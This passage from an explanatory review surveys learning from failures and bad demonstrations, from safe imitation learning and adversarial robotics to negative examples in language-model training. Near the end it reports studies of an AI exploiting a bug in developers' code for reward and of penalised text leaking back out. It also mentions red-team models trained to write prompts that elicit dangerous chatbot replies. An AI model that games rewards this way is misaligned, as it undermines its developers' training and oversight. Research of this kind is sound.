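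The ten bad runs came from the same source as most of the mixture, so they showed the learner little new behaviour, and most of their value must have come from their labels. Antagonists would supply labels too, along with behaviour that may be missing from the mixture. This experiment doesn't test how much that behaviour would add.

The experiment doesn't measure safety either. The bad runs were bad because the agent was unskilled, and the score is based only on task reward. Learning not to walk clumsily is useful for a robot, but a skilled driver who runs red lights would also score well on this kind of test.

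Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL's safety on simulated tasks that included walking and swimming under a speed limit, and report that it satisfied the cost constraints without losing return. Its median safety performance across all their tasks was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. Like the gap between UNIQ and SafeDICE, this is a difference between algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the value of the non-preferred runs. Measuring that value would require a version of SafeMIL that learned without them, but its cost network can't be trained without something to contrast with the mixture.

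### SafeDICE on 38 tasks

Most of these methods did well in the papers that introduced them, each on a handful of tasks. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. It trained several methods on 38 existing tasks, including robot navigation, running and simulated driving, using recordings from a public benchmark.

Their own method, DexDICE, doesn't use labelled bad demonstrations. It learns from safe runs, which may be slow, and high-return runs, which may be unsafe, together with a large unlabelled set. The policy has to match the high-return behaviour as closely as it can without leaving the territory of the safe runs:

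$$\min_\pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \| d^{\mathrm{perf}}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{supp}(d^\pi) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(d^{\mathrm{safe}})$$

The support (supp) of a policy is the set of state-action pairs it ever visits. This condition restricts which pairs the learner may visit, but not how often. If the safe driver takes the motorway on one trip in twenty, the learner may take it every time.

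To estimate which pairs are safe, DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the whole dataset. It then accepts any pair that scores at or above the 1st percentile of the safe demonstrations' scores. The unlabelled data thus plays a similar role to the learner's own runs in GAIL.

Seo and colleagues used ten safe runs and ten high-return runs per task. The unlabelled set was the full dataset, which ranged from about 650 to 5,700 runs. In the table, the return is on a scale where 1 is the best run in the data, and a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit:

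| Group of tasks | Clone of the high-return runs: return / cost | Tasks within the limit | DexDICE: return / cost | Tasks within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.46 / 1.99 | 3 of 21 | 0.37 / 0.71 | 17 of 21 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.57 / 1.47 | 1 of 8 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 7 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.76 / 1.68 | 1 of 9 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 7 of 9 |

DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, while the clone did so on only 5. But the clone is a weak baseline for safety because it was trained to copy runs chosen for their return.

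In a separate comparison, SafeDICE broke the cost limit on 20 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the labelled bad runs, which they argue covered too little of the unsafe behaviour and left gaps for the policy to exploit. If so, antagonists trained to fill those gaps could help SafeDICE.

However, their results contain some evidence against this explanation. They also tested COptiDICE, a related method, and gave it the true reward and cost of every recorded step, so its labels had no gaps. It still broke the limit on 19 tasks. SafeDICE's four worst navigation tasks involve driving in circles within boundaries. On these, its costs were 2.3 to 4.0 times the limit, and COptiDICE's were 2.3 to 4.6 times. Seo and colleagues attribute COptiDICE's failures to keeping the policy close to the overall distribution of the data. SafeDICE belongs to the same family and may have the same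 weakness. FISOR, which has a different design but had access to the same true rewards and costs as COptiDICE, met the limit on 34 tasks.

A shortage of safe behaviour to copy may also have contributed. According to the appendix, SafeDICE learned from the bad runs and the high-return runs. In the four circling tasks, only 3% to 9% of the high-return runs were safe. In the other 12 navigation tasks, between 20% and 47% were safe, and SafeDICE's cost was never more than 4% over the limit. Subtracting the bad behaviour from a dataset doesn't help much if little safe behaviour is left, and adding antagonist recordings to the bad runs wouldn't supply any more of it.

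Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real wheeled robot that had to drive to a goal past two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick. Ten were fast and possibly unsafe, ten were slow and safe, and the remaining 94 had no label. Each trained policy then made ten attempts:

| Method | Reached the goal | Average time when successful | Time spent too close to an obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
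| Clone of the safe runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The clone had seen only safe driving but still came too close to the obstacles, as one would expect if small errors carried it into positions that the ten safe runs did not cover. The difference in distance from the obstacles is more convincing than the difference in success rate, which could easily be luck. If two failures were scattered at random over the 20 attempts, both would fall to the clone about 24% of the time.

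DexDICE corrected the problem with more recordings of ordinary driving and no labelled failures. An engineer who already has many unsorted runs could therefore try it before collecting bad demonstrations. To find out what failures would add, one could label the near misses among the 114 runs as bad and train UNIQ or SafeDICE on the same robot.

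## Is an agent trained to fail the best source of bad demonstrations?

Besides using careless or unskilled agents, researchers have obtained failures by crashing real drones, altering recordings of good driving, sorting a learner's own runs or disturbing its environment. No experiment seems to have trained the same learner once on an antagonist's recordings and once on failures from another source. The case for antagonists therefore depends on whether they find failures that the other methods miss, and on how much effort that takes.

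### Crashing on purpose

An antagonist needs RL only if failures are hard to find. Indoors, a drone can crash just by flying in a straight line. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a cheap drone this way for 40 hours in 20 environments and collected 11,500 crashes. After each crash, the drone returned to its starting point and set off in a new random direction. Its accelerometer registered the moment of impact, so nobody had to label the crashes.

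Gandhi and colleagues considered two other ways to collect crashes. A person could have steered the drone into objects, but human intuition would have biased which ones. An existing navigation system would have crashed too rarely, and only in its own characteristic ways. An antagonist would crash often, but its crashes could also lack variety, because it tends to repeat the crash it has learned.

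The group labelled the first part of each flight as good and the last part as bad, and ignored the middle. This is a simple way to decide which actions caused the crash, although it suits a slow drone better than a car with a long braking distance. A network then learned to judge from a camera image whether it was safe to fly straight ahead. In use, it judges the whole image, the left part and the right part separately, and the drone turns towards the safer side. Flying with this policy produced a second round of crashes, which were harder examples because they happened only where the policy failed.

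The table gives the average distance in metres before a collision, over five flights per method in each place. The depth-based method steers by a network's estimate of how far away things are, and the human pilots saw only the drone's camera image:

| Place | Depth-based | Trained on crashes | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor with a glass door | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (also used in training) | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
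| Entrance hall (also used in training) | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Narrow corridor | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Narrow corridor with chairs | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Passages with right-angled turns | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The crash-trained drone flew 1.9 to 9 times as far as the depth-based one. Its biggest relative advantage was at the glass door, which the depth network tended not to detect. But the crash-trained drone was not compared with one trained only on good flights.

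A survey, *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), allows an indirect comparison. It reports that a later network, which predicts the distance to a collision, flew without colliding for 1.7 times as long as the crash-trained drone and 4.6 times as long as a drone that imitated an expert pilot. Dividing the two figures suggests that the crash-trained drone lasted about 2.7 times as long as the imitator. The systems also differed in training data and hardware, so this is only a rough guide to what the crashes contributed.

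Data from real crashes avoids any mismatch between a simulator and the world, but collecting it was affordable here only because the drone's protective hull was cheap to replace.

### Altering good driving

A less destructive option is to alter good demonstrations. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this in *ChauffeurNet* at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They had 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of driving, but found that plain imitation was not enough. On a narrow street, for instance, the trained model could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it when there was room to pass.

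Their program takes a recorded stretch of driving and shifts its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and its heading by up to 60 degrees. It then fits a smooth path through the new midpoint and the original start and end. The program discards paths that bend too sharply but keeps those that leave the road or run into another vehicle. Each altered example counts a tenth as much as a real one, to keep the network from learning to swerve.

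An altered path is mainly a lesson in recovery, since it leads the car back to where the expert was going. The information that a collision is bad comes from an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH} \sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\, O_k(x,y)$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted likelihood that the car will cover pixel $(x,y)$ of a top-down map at step $k$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. $W$ and $H$ are the map's width and height. Any overlap raises the loss, so training moves the predicted path away from other road users. The recording already contains their positions, so this loss needs neither RL nor a simulator that models their reactions.

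Bansal and colleagues report that the altered paths and the added losses both mattered, and that the final model drove a real car. The failures they created are more realistic than a typical antagonist's, since each begins and ends with competent driving. But these failures stay close to what the expert did. An antagonist could show what happens when a car takes a bend at twice the usual speed, which shifting the path by half a metre will not produce. The method also depends on the simplified map, because altering raw camera images to match a new path would be much harder.

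### The learner's own failures

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) treats all the learner's runs as negative, whether they failed or not. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) first sorts them into good and bad. A run is good if its return is above a threshold and its safety cost is within the limit. It is bad if its return is below a second threshold or its safety cost exceeds the limit. The paper's algorithm, SIM, trains the policy to move away from the bad runs while counting the good ones as part of the policy's own behaviour. The policy supplies new runs of both kinds as it improves.

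The starting policy has to fail often enough to be useful, so Hoang and colleagues trained it with a cost limit of 28 when the real limit was 18. This produced more high-reward but unsafe runs. These runs resemble the mistakes the learner is likely to make, whereas an antagonist may spend its time in states a competent agent would never visit.

On two simulated driving tasks, learning from both good and bad runs worked better than learning from either alone. The theory helps explain this. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 10 in four runs out of five, and in the fifth it earns 2 and breaks the limit. If it could drop the bad runs and keep the good ones in the same proportions, its average reward would rise from 8.4 to 10. A policy that learns only from the bad runs has no guarantee of improving in this way, because it can avoid them by doing something else that earns nothing.

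SIM works poorly when the learner rarely succeeds, because it has almost no good runs to keep. It would also be slow to learn about rare dangers, since it records only the failures its own policies run into.

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the external judge. It uses each run twice. If a robot aims for point B but ends up at point C, the run is a good demonstration of how to reach C and evidence against the same actions as a way to reach B. A second network learns from the robot's own runs which states are a few steps apart, and its estimate of how close C is to B determines how strongly the run counts against those actions.

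Earlier actions count for less, by a factor of $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left in the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action ten steps before the end has about 35% of the weight of one at the end. This weighting takes much less computation than testing whether the agent could have recovered, but it assumes that late actions are more to blame. Failure also means only missing the goal, so under Zhang and colleagues' learned distance, a robot that reaches B after knocking someone over has succeeded.

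### Disturbing the learner

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017. It trains a protagonist alongside an adversary that gets a reward when the protagonist fails. The adversary might push a walking robot or change the wind while the protagonist keeps trying to succeed, whereas an IBM antagonist controls the failing agent's actions.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to ships, using numerical search instead of a trained adversary. The search looks for movements of a second vessel that make the learner break the international rules for avoiding collisions. The second vessel must obey the rules too, so it can't ram the learner. Each successful search adds a scenario to the pool the learner trains on.

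They tried three search methods and compared the resulting policies with one trained on random traffic, each on 10,000 random and 10,000 adversarial test scenarios. The ranges cover the three search methods:

| Test scenarios | Training scenarios | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rules when they applied | Obeyed the rules, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random | 75.1% | 78.3% | 95.7% |
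| Random | Adversarial | 44.3–46.7% | 89.2–90.0% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Adversarial | Random | 30.6% | 35.9% | 57.6% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 26.3–27.4% | 71.7–73.3% | 86.7–86.8% |

The benefit depends heavily on the traffic. In the adversarial scenarios, the share of runs with a violation fell from 42.4% to about 13%. In random traffic it fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%, because the adversarially trained ships got into more encounters where the rules applied. They also reached their goal much less often. An operator who expects ordinary traffic might reasonably prefer the first policy.

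*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study of moon landings, found a similar trade-off. The researchers first trained a simulated lander with random disturbances, then let an adversary control the disturbances within the same bounds. The adversary could apply an outside force, tilt the thrust or reduce the engine's efficiency, and it was rewarded for how far the lander missed the pad. It found sequences of disturbances that badly degraded the lander's performance, even though the lander had already been trained to withstand random ones. Further training against the adversary helped when disturbances were strong but made landings somewhat less precise when they were mild.

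Failures of this kind would be awkward to reuse as bad demonstrations. If a gust pushes a drone into a wall, the action it was taking may have been safe in still air. Labelling that action as bad makes sense only if the recorded state includes the wind. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues' lander observes its disturbances, so its recorded states would include them, but many real vehicles cannot measure every disturbance that affects them.

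### Failures near the edge of safe behaviour

Repeating one quick crash adds little information about where safe behaviour ends. In the maze, if the good demonstrations include a step of 0.05 towards a wall, and the antagonist always takes the full step of 0.1 and hits it, the longest safe step could be anywhere between the two. A thousand more full steps would leave that gap of 0.05 unchanged, but one bad step of 0.06 would reduce it to 0.01.

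Giving each antagonist a different reward and different starting states would spread the failures over more situations. The maritime study does something similar by drawing the second vessel's starting position from three sets, designed to produce crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. The search then has to try all three, even if failures are easy to find only in crossings. But variety alone doesn't bring the failures closer to the boundary with success, since the antagonists may all hit a wall at full speed, each in a different way.

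One way to get closer is to penalise the antagonist for straying from normal behaviour. If $F$ is its reward for failing and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy that behaves normally, such as a clone of the good demonstrations, the antagonist $\pi_A$ could maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[F] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{F(a)/\beta}$. Suppose a normal driver nearly always keeps to the lane, sometimes drifts towards the kerb, and once in a thousand times jerks the wheel. Let these actions lead to a crash with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1:

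| Action | Normal driver | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the lane | 90% | 2% | 40% | 84% |
| Drift | 9.9% | 39% | 53% | 15% |
| Jerk the wheel | 0.1% | 59% | 7% | 0.3% |

The antagonist mostly jerks the wheel when the penalty is weak and mostly drives normally when it is strong. With a penalty in between, it mostly drifts, which is the mistake a learner is more likely to make and needs to recognise. The engineer has to find this middle range by trial and error.

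In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) worked with a world model of Minecraft, a network that predicts the next frames of video from the player's actions. Their adversary plays the game and gets a reward when the world model predicts badly. The world model then trains on the runs it predicted badly, mixed with human play. The reference policy was an existing agent that had learned from videos of people playing.

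With the weakest penalty tested, 0.5, the adversary learned to swing the camera around, ending at roughly twice the camera speed of the others. This kept the prediction error high without showing the model much worth learning. Güzel and colleagues identified 27 combinations of actions that appeared in some adversary's runs but not in the human data or the reference agent's runs. None of the 27 appeared in the runs of the adversary with the 0.5 penalty, and a penalty of 1.0 produced more of them than 1.5 did.

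Training the model on recordings from one adversary with a penalty of 1.0 reduced its errors in predicted motion on the 27 combinations by 9.1%, compared with the same amount of extra training on the reference agent's runs. So an adversary can find useful data that ordinary play misses, if something keeps it close to ordinary play. The evidence is thin, with one training run per setting. It is also indirect, because this adversary is rewarded for surprising another network. Its recordings need not show the player failing, and the model learns from them what the game does rather than what a player should avoid.

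*RobotAPO* produces failures that are close to successes without any agent acting them out. Li, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates a video of a robot carrying out an instruction. Other software then converts the video into movements. Small errors in the video, such as an object moving before the gripper touches it, can ruin the result. The researchers began with 10,000 of the model's own failed videos and paired each with a recording of a real robot doing the same task from the same first frame.

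The adversary adds harder examples. It starts from a successful video with noise added, which the generator would normally clean up. If $\hat u_\pi$ is the generator's prediction of how to do this and $\hat u_a$ is the prediction of an adversary trained to favour failures, the altered version uses

$$\hat u_h = \hat u_\pi + \lambda(\hat u_a - \hat u_\pi)$$

A small $\lambda$ leaves the scene almost unchanged but slightly closer to failure. The generator then learns to prefer the original, while the adversary learns to make the choice harder.

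In tests on a real robot, successes rose from 17 out of 51 trials to 25 with the failed videos alone, and to 33 with the adversary as well. If the trials were independent, a gap as large as the one between 25 and 33 would occur by chance about one time in nine. With the adversary but without the terms that hold the generator close to successful videos, the robot succeeded only 18 times. As in PROWL, the adversary seems to have helped only when it was constrained.

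Li and colleagues' method suits a video generator better than a driving agent. It treats each altered video as a failure without testing it, but an altered driving action that looks dangerous might turn out to be harmless. An antagonist's crash, by contrast, has actually happened, at least in the simulator.

### Why not simply penalise failure?

To train an antagonist, an engineer needs a failure signal and an environment where it can fail safely. With both, the engineer could instead train the protagonist directly in that environment and penalize it whenever it fails. That would avoid the need to train antagonists, label their recordings and fit a second learner to the labels.

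Pham and colleagues mainly reply that the penalty is hard to set, and their simulated arm shows that this is a real problem. Their maze experiment supports the reply only in part, because the agents with and without learned limits had the same penalty for hitting a wall. It shows that adding limits can improve on one penalty, but not that limits can replace that penalty or would beat a better-chosen one.

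There are also ways to set the weight automatically. Lagrangian methods replace the fixed penalty with a multiplier $\lambda$ and look for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d\right)$$

where $d$ is the highest acceptable cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below. The engineer has to choose an acceptable level of risk, which is usually easier than guessing how many points a collision is worth.

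SIM provides the best evidence that labelled failures can beat even this. Hoang and colleagues compared it with a Lagrangian version of PPO and three other constrained methods on six tasks, and on all six it earned the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit. However, SIM had the advantage of starting from a policy that the Lagrangian method had already trained, and its failures came from the learner, not an antagonist. Bad demonstrations may leave parameters that are more convenient to tune, but someone must still set return thresholds for SIM and $\beta$ for a restrained antagonist.

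A better argument for antagonists is that a penalty teaches a learner only about failures it runs into. The ships trained on random traffic had the same penalty for breaking the rules as the others, but broke them far more often in difficult encounters, even though Müller and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the random-traffic version. Searching for failures evidently added something the penalty alone could not.

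But those ships learned from the penalty after the search had put them in difficulty, and nobody recorded a bad demonstration. This suggests a hybrid in which an antagonist finds dangerous states, and the protagonist starts from them and is penalised if it fails. This hybrid would be a serious competitor to the IBM proposal. The antagonist's actions would no longer need labels, because the protagonist would learn for itself which actions lead to a crash.

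Bad demonstrations could still be worth the trouble if engineers can reuse them. A penalised learner has to rediscover the walls each time its task changes, while engineers can use recordings and learned limits to train the next agent too. If training the antagonists took 20 million simulator steps and saved each later protagonist 5 million, the savings would equal the initial training after four tasks. Such savings are plausible but untested. Pham and colleagues reused their limits only to train a policy in the same maze, and those limits may have depended on the target's position.

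Another reply is that antagonists confine the failures to a simulator. As in the comparison with GAIL, this matters only when the protagonist must learn on real hardware or from recordings, perhaps because the simulator is good enough to show a crash but not to teach skilled driving. The drone experiment gives this some support, because a policy trained on past crashes flew well in four new places. But those crashes were real, partly because Gandhi and colleagues doubted that simulated rooms are enough like cluttered real ones.

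### Harms without a failure signal

A simulator can report a collision because somebody has written a test for it. It usually has no test for frightening a pedestrian, blocking a fire exit or wearing out a gearbox. Without a test, an antagonist is not rewarded for demonstrating these harms, and a learner trained with penalties is not penalised for causing them. Learned limits would not help either, because they may permit passing a pedestrian at 20 cm if no recording marks that as bad.

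Even written rules can be hard to turn into a signal. Müller and colleagues used only one other vessel because the rules describe encounters between two. With more vessels, a ship may have to hold its course for one and give way to another, so a signal based on both rules would indicate a failure whatever the ship did. An antagonist trained on that signal could earn its reward by steering into crowded water, and its recordings would include unavoidable violations labelled as mistakes.

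People can label harms that no program detects, such as standing too close to someone in the telepresence study. An antagonist would never be rewarded for finding these failures. But human labelling is slow and somewhat noisy. For *RobotAPO*, annotators reviewed 12,935 generated videos to find 10,000 clear failures. Two annotators judged each video independently and agreed on its category 82% of the time, and a panel settled the rest.

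## Do negative examples help language models in the same way?

When a language model solves maths problems, a program can label the failures without human effort by comparing each final answer with the correct one. This makes it easier than in robotics to measure how much failures contribute to learning.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers is behavioural cloning (BC) and uses the same log-likelihood objective. A bad demonstration is a wrong answer, or one that a human rater rejected in favour of another. The label again covers the whole trajectory, even if only one step of the reasoning was wrong.

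### Where the probability goes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what happens when RL penalises a wrong answer. The model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every possible next token $v$, and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi_v$. If the wrong answer contained the token $y$, the penalty changes the logits in proportion to

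$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y (1 - \pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \pi_v \pi_y & \text{if } v \ne y \end{cases}$$

Suppose the next token could be 6, 7 or 9, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 7 is correct. If the model writes 6 and is penalised, the logits change by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which moves the probabilities to about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The penalty contained no information about which answer was right, but most of the freed probability goes to 7 because it was already likelier than 9. If 9 had been correct, most of the freed probability would still have gone to 7, and training would then have had to penalise 7 as well.

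Negative examples therefore work best when the model already has good alternatives, which a pretrained language model often has but a robot's policy lacks at the start of training.

The factor $1 - \pi_y$ partly protects harmless steps. A token with a probability of 0.99, such as one that grammar requires, loses only about 0.01 from its logit. But many valid steps are less probable and so get less protection. *ResRL* (2026) points out that penalising a wrong answer also lowers the probability of valid tokens that it shares with right answers. This is another form of the problem of pulling away from rest.

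Preference training uses pairs of answers instead. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to a question $q$ is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. Only the difference between the two terms matters. If the chosen answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ would still fall, from 0.69 to 0.63. The freed probability would have gone to answers that nobody had labelled.

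### Learning from right answers or wrong ones

To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 maths problems. It wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked them. One version of the model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt, and then the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts:

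| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, learning only from wrong answers did about as well as learning only from right ones. With 256 attempts, learning from wrong answers was clearly better, because rewarding right answers concentrates the probability on a few of them and makes the attempts more alike. AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise there from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems. Varied attempts are useful to someone who can check many and keep the best, but a car gets only one attempt at a junction, so the one-attempt scores are the better guide for safety.

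When a model trained only on wrong answers, its performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. The version that also gave right answers a small weight did not have this problem.

Later work found similar results, with some conditions. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method that learns only from wrong answers had the best average score over 16 attempts among the RL methods tested, on both models. It came second once, on the test where the checking program missed the most wrong answers, so it too depends on a good failure signal. *EAPO* (2026) compared training on good answers, bad answers and both, using questions with no single correct answer. An AI judge scored the model trained on good answers higher than the one trained on bad answers, and training on both gave the best balance of quality and variety.

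*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) suggests that some loss is hard to avoid. It models training as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. Once each strategy suits only some problems, any update that raises the average one-attempt score must lower the chance of success on at least one problem.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports the result closest to the case for antagonists. GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when every answer is right. Adding unsuccessful attempts raised a small model's average score from 29.4 to 32.0, with a gain in all three training runs. Fine-tuning on successful answers alone was less reliable. On the MATH test it corrected 25 answers but introduced 25 new errors, and on AIME 2024 it introduced about twice as many errors as it corrected.

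### Contrasting a good model with a bad one

Most of these experiments used the learner's own mistakes. Another approach is to train a separate model on bad text and steer away from outputs to which that model assigns high probability.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 toxic ones. The original model then chose each token $x$ with a probability proportional to

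$$P(x) \left(\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P$, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities from the original model, the expert and the anti-expert. They set $\alpha = 2$, so a word four times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert keeps only a sixteenth of its original weight.

For 52% of harmless prompts, at least one of 25 continuations by the original model was toxic. This fell to 46% with the expert on its own, 19% when the original model was contrasted with the anti-expert, and 13% with all three. Bad examples were therefore more useful than good ones here, although the test of the expert on its own involved no contrast.

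The order reversed when Liu and colleagues aimed for positive text instead of non-toxic text. From neutral prompts, the positive expert alone produced positive text 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the contrast with a negative anti-expert and 94% for all three models together. Text that avoids being negative can still be neutral, so bad examples are better for ruling something out than for specifying a goal.

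Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then ranked each option by its log-likelihood under the first copy minus that under the second. On school science questions, the original model scored 60%, the right-answer copy 66%, and the two copies together 81%. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average.

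Such a small number of wrong answers can't teach a model much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible wrong answers. Training on right answers hardly lowered that probability, while the copy trained with wrong answers learned to recognise the plausible ones. It learned most from near misses, which fits the earlier argument for recording failures close to the edge of safe behaviour.

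However, the contrast still reached 70% when the "wrong answers" were unrelated text from another test, so some of the gain must come from the subtraction itself, perhaps because it cancels the advantage an option gets from common wording. The method can't easily generate text, so the results cover only choices from a list.

### A model trained to be convincingly wrong

An anti-expert imitates bad text that people have written. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to IBM's proposal by using RL to train a model to get maths problems wrong. The model gets a reward of 1 for a wrong answer in the required format, plus bonuses if the reasoning looks sound to two automatic judges. A right answer gets only a small bonus, and breaking the format incurs a penalty of 1.

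The target model then learns by DPO, with its own right answers as the chosen examples and the other model's wrong answers as the rejected ones. Di and colleagues also tried ordinary wrong answers, and answers from a model trained with a simpler reward based on an AI judge. They therefore made the comparison that seems to be missing in robotics, between an antagonist's failures and failures from another source. The table gives the average score on seven tests of maths and general reasoning. (The published averages are lower because they divide the total of the seven scores by eight.)

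| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL alone | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then wrong answers trained with a simpler reward | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the convincing wrong answers beat RL alone on all three models, by at most 0.6 points. Results also varied between tests. On the 7B model, the score on a general science test rose from 85.7 to 90.4, but the score on a harder one fell from 39.9 to 36.4. The harm from a badly designed antagonist can evidently exceed the benefit from a good one.

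Without the format rule, the model could count as wrong just by leaving out its final answer, much as a driving antagonist can steer into the nearest wall. When Di and colleagues trained the original 7B model on such failures, its average maths score fell from 33.3 to 31.5. When they used failures produced with the full reward, the score rose from 33.3 to 34.5.

Developers also train models to write difficult prompts, such as ones that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. Such a model changes the situation the learner faces, as the second vessel does in the maritime experiments. The chatbot's harmful reply, rather than the prompt, could become a bad demonstration.

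### Learning constraints from text

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose that language models learn safety constraints from positive and negative demonstrations, much as IBM's constraint network does. They tested the idea in a five-by-five grid with one dangerous cell. The agent sees the grid as text, such as "You are in room (2, 1)". The learner uses safe and unsafe runs to estimate the probability that each move breaks the constraint, and RL then penalises moves with a high estimate. Although the paper's title refers to natural language constraints, the learned constraint is a set of probabilities.

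These are the results with DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged over ten trials:

| Constraint | Reached the goal safely | Entries into danger per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% | 1.34 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 20% | 0 |
| Written by hand | 90% | 0.08 |

The agent with the learned constraint never entered the dangerous cell, even after Chua and colleagues added a second one, but it seldom reached the goal. Its success rate had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, as it would if the agent always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. The labels may have made it too cautious, because every move in an unsafe run counts as a violation. The task was manageable, since the success rate with the hand-written constraint was high.

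### When penalised text comes back

A bad demonstration also shows how to fail. This hardly matters when the failure is driving into a wall, but it could matter when the failure is exploiting a software bug. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, considers an AI that finds a bug in its developers' code and exploits it for reward. If training penalises this, the model may memorise the bug to avoid exploiting it, and could later use that memory to exploit it.

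Roger tested whether such a leak is possible with a small model, Pythia-160M, and random passwords of 16 tokens:

1. The model learned to generate random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO penalised 2,560 particular passwords after that word, so the model memorised which ones to avoid.
3. Roger trained the model to produce 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalties after "regular" continued.

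The experiment tested whether "reverse" would also make the model produce the remaining 5%, which it had seen only as text to avoid. With "reverse", the model gave that 5% about 13% more probability than chance, a small but consistent effect over eight runs.

Roger designed the setup to produce a leak. He explicitly trained the model to reproduce most of the penalised passwords, and the effect appeared only when he froze half of the network during the memorisation step, and then only in some models. The experiment therefore shows that penalising text doesn't necessarily erase it, but provides little evidence of how often leaks would happen in ordinary training. Leaving secrets and working exploits out of generated bad demonstrations would be a sensible precaution.

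### Good examples with reasons

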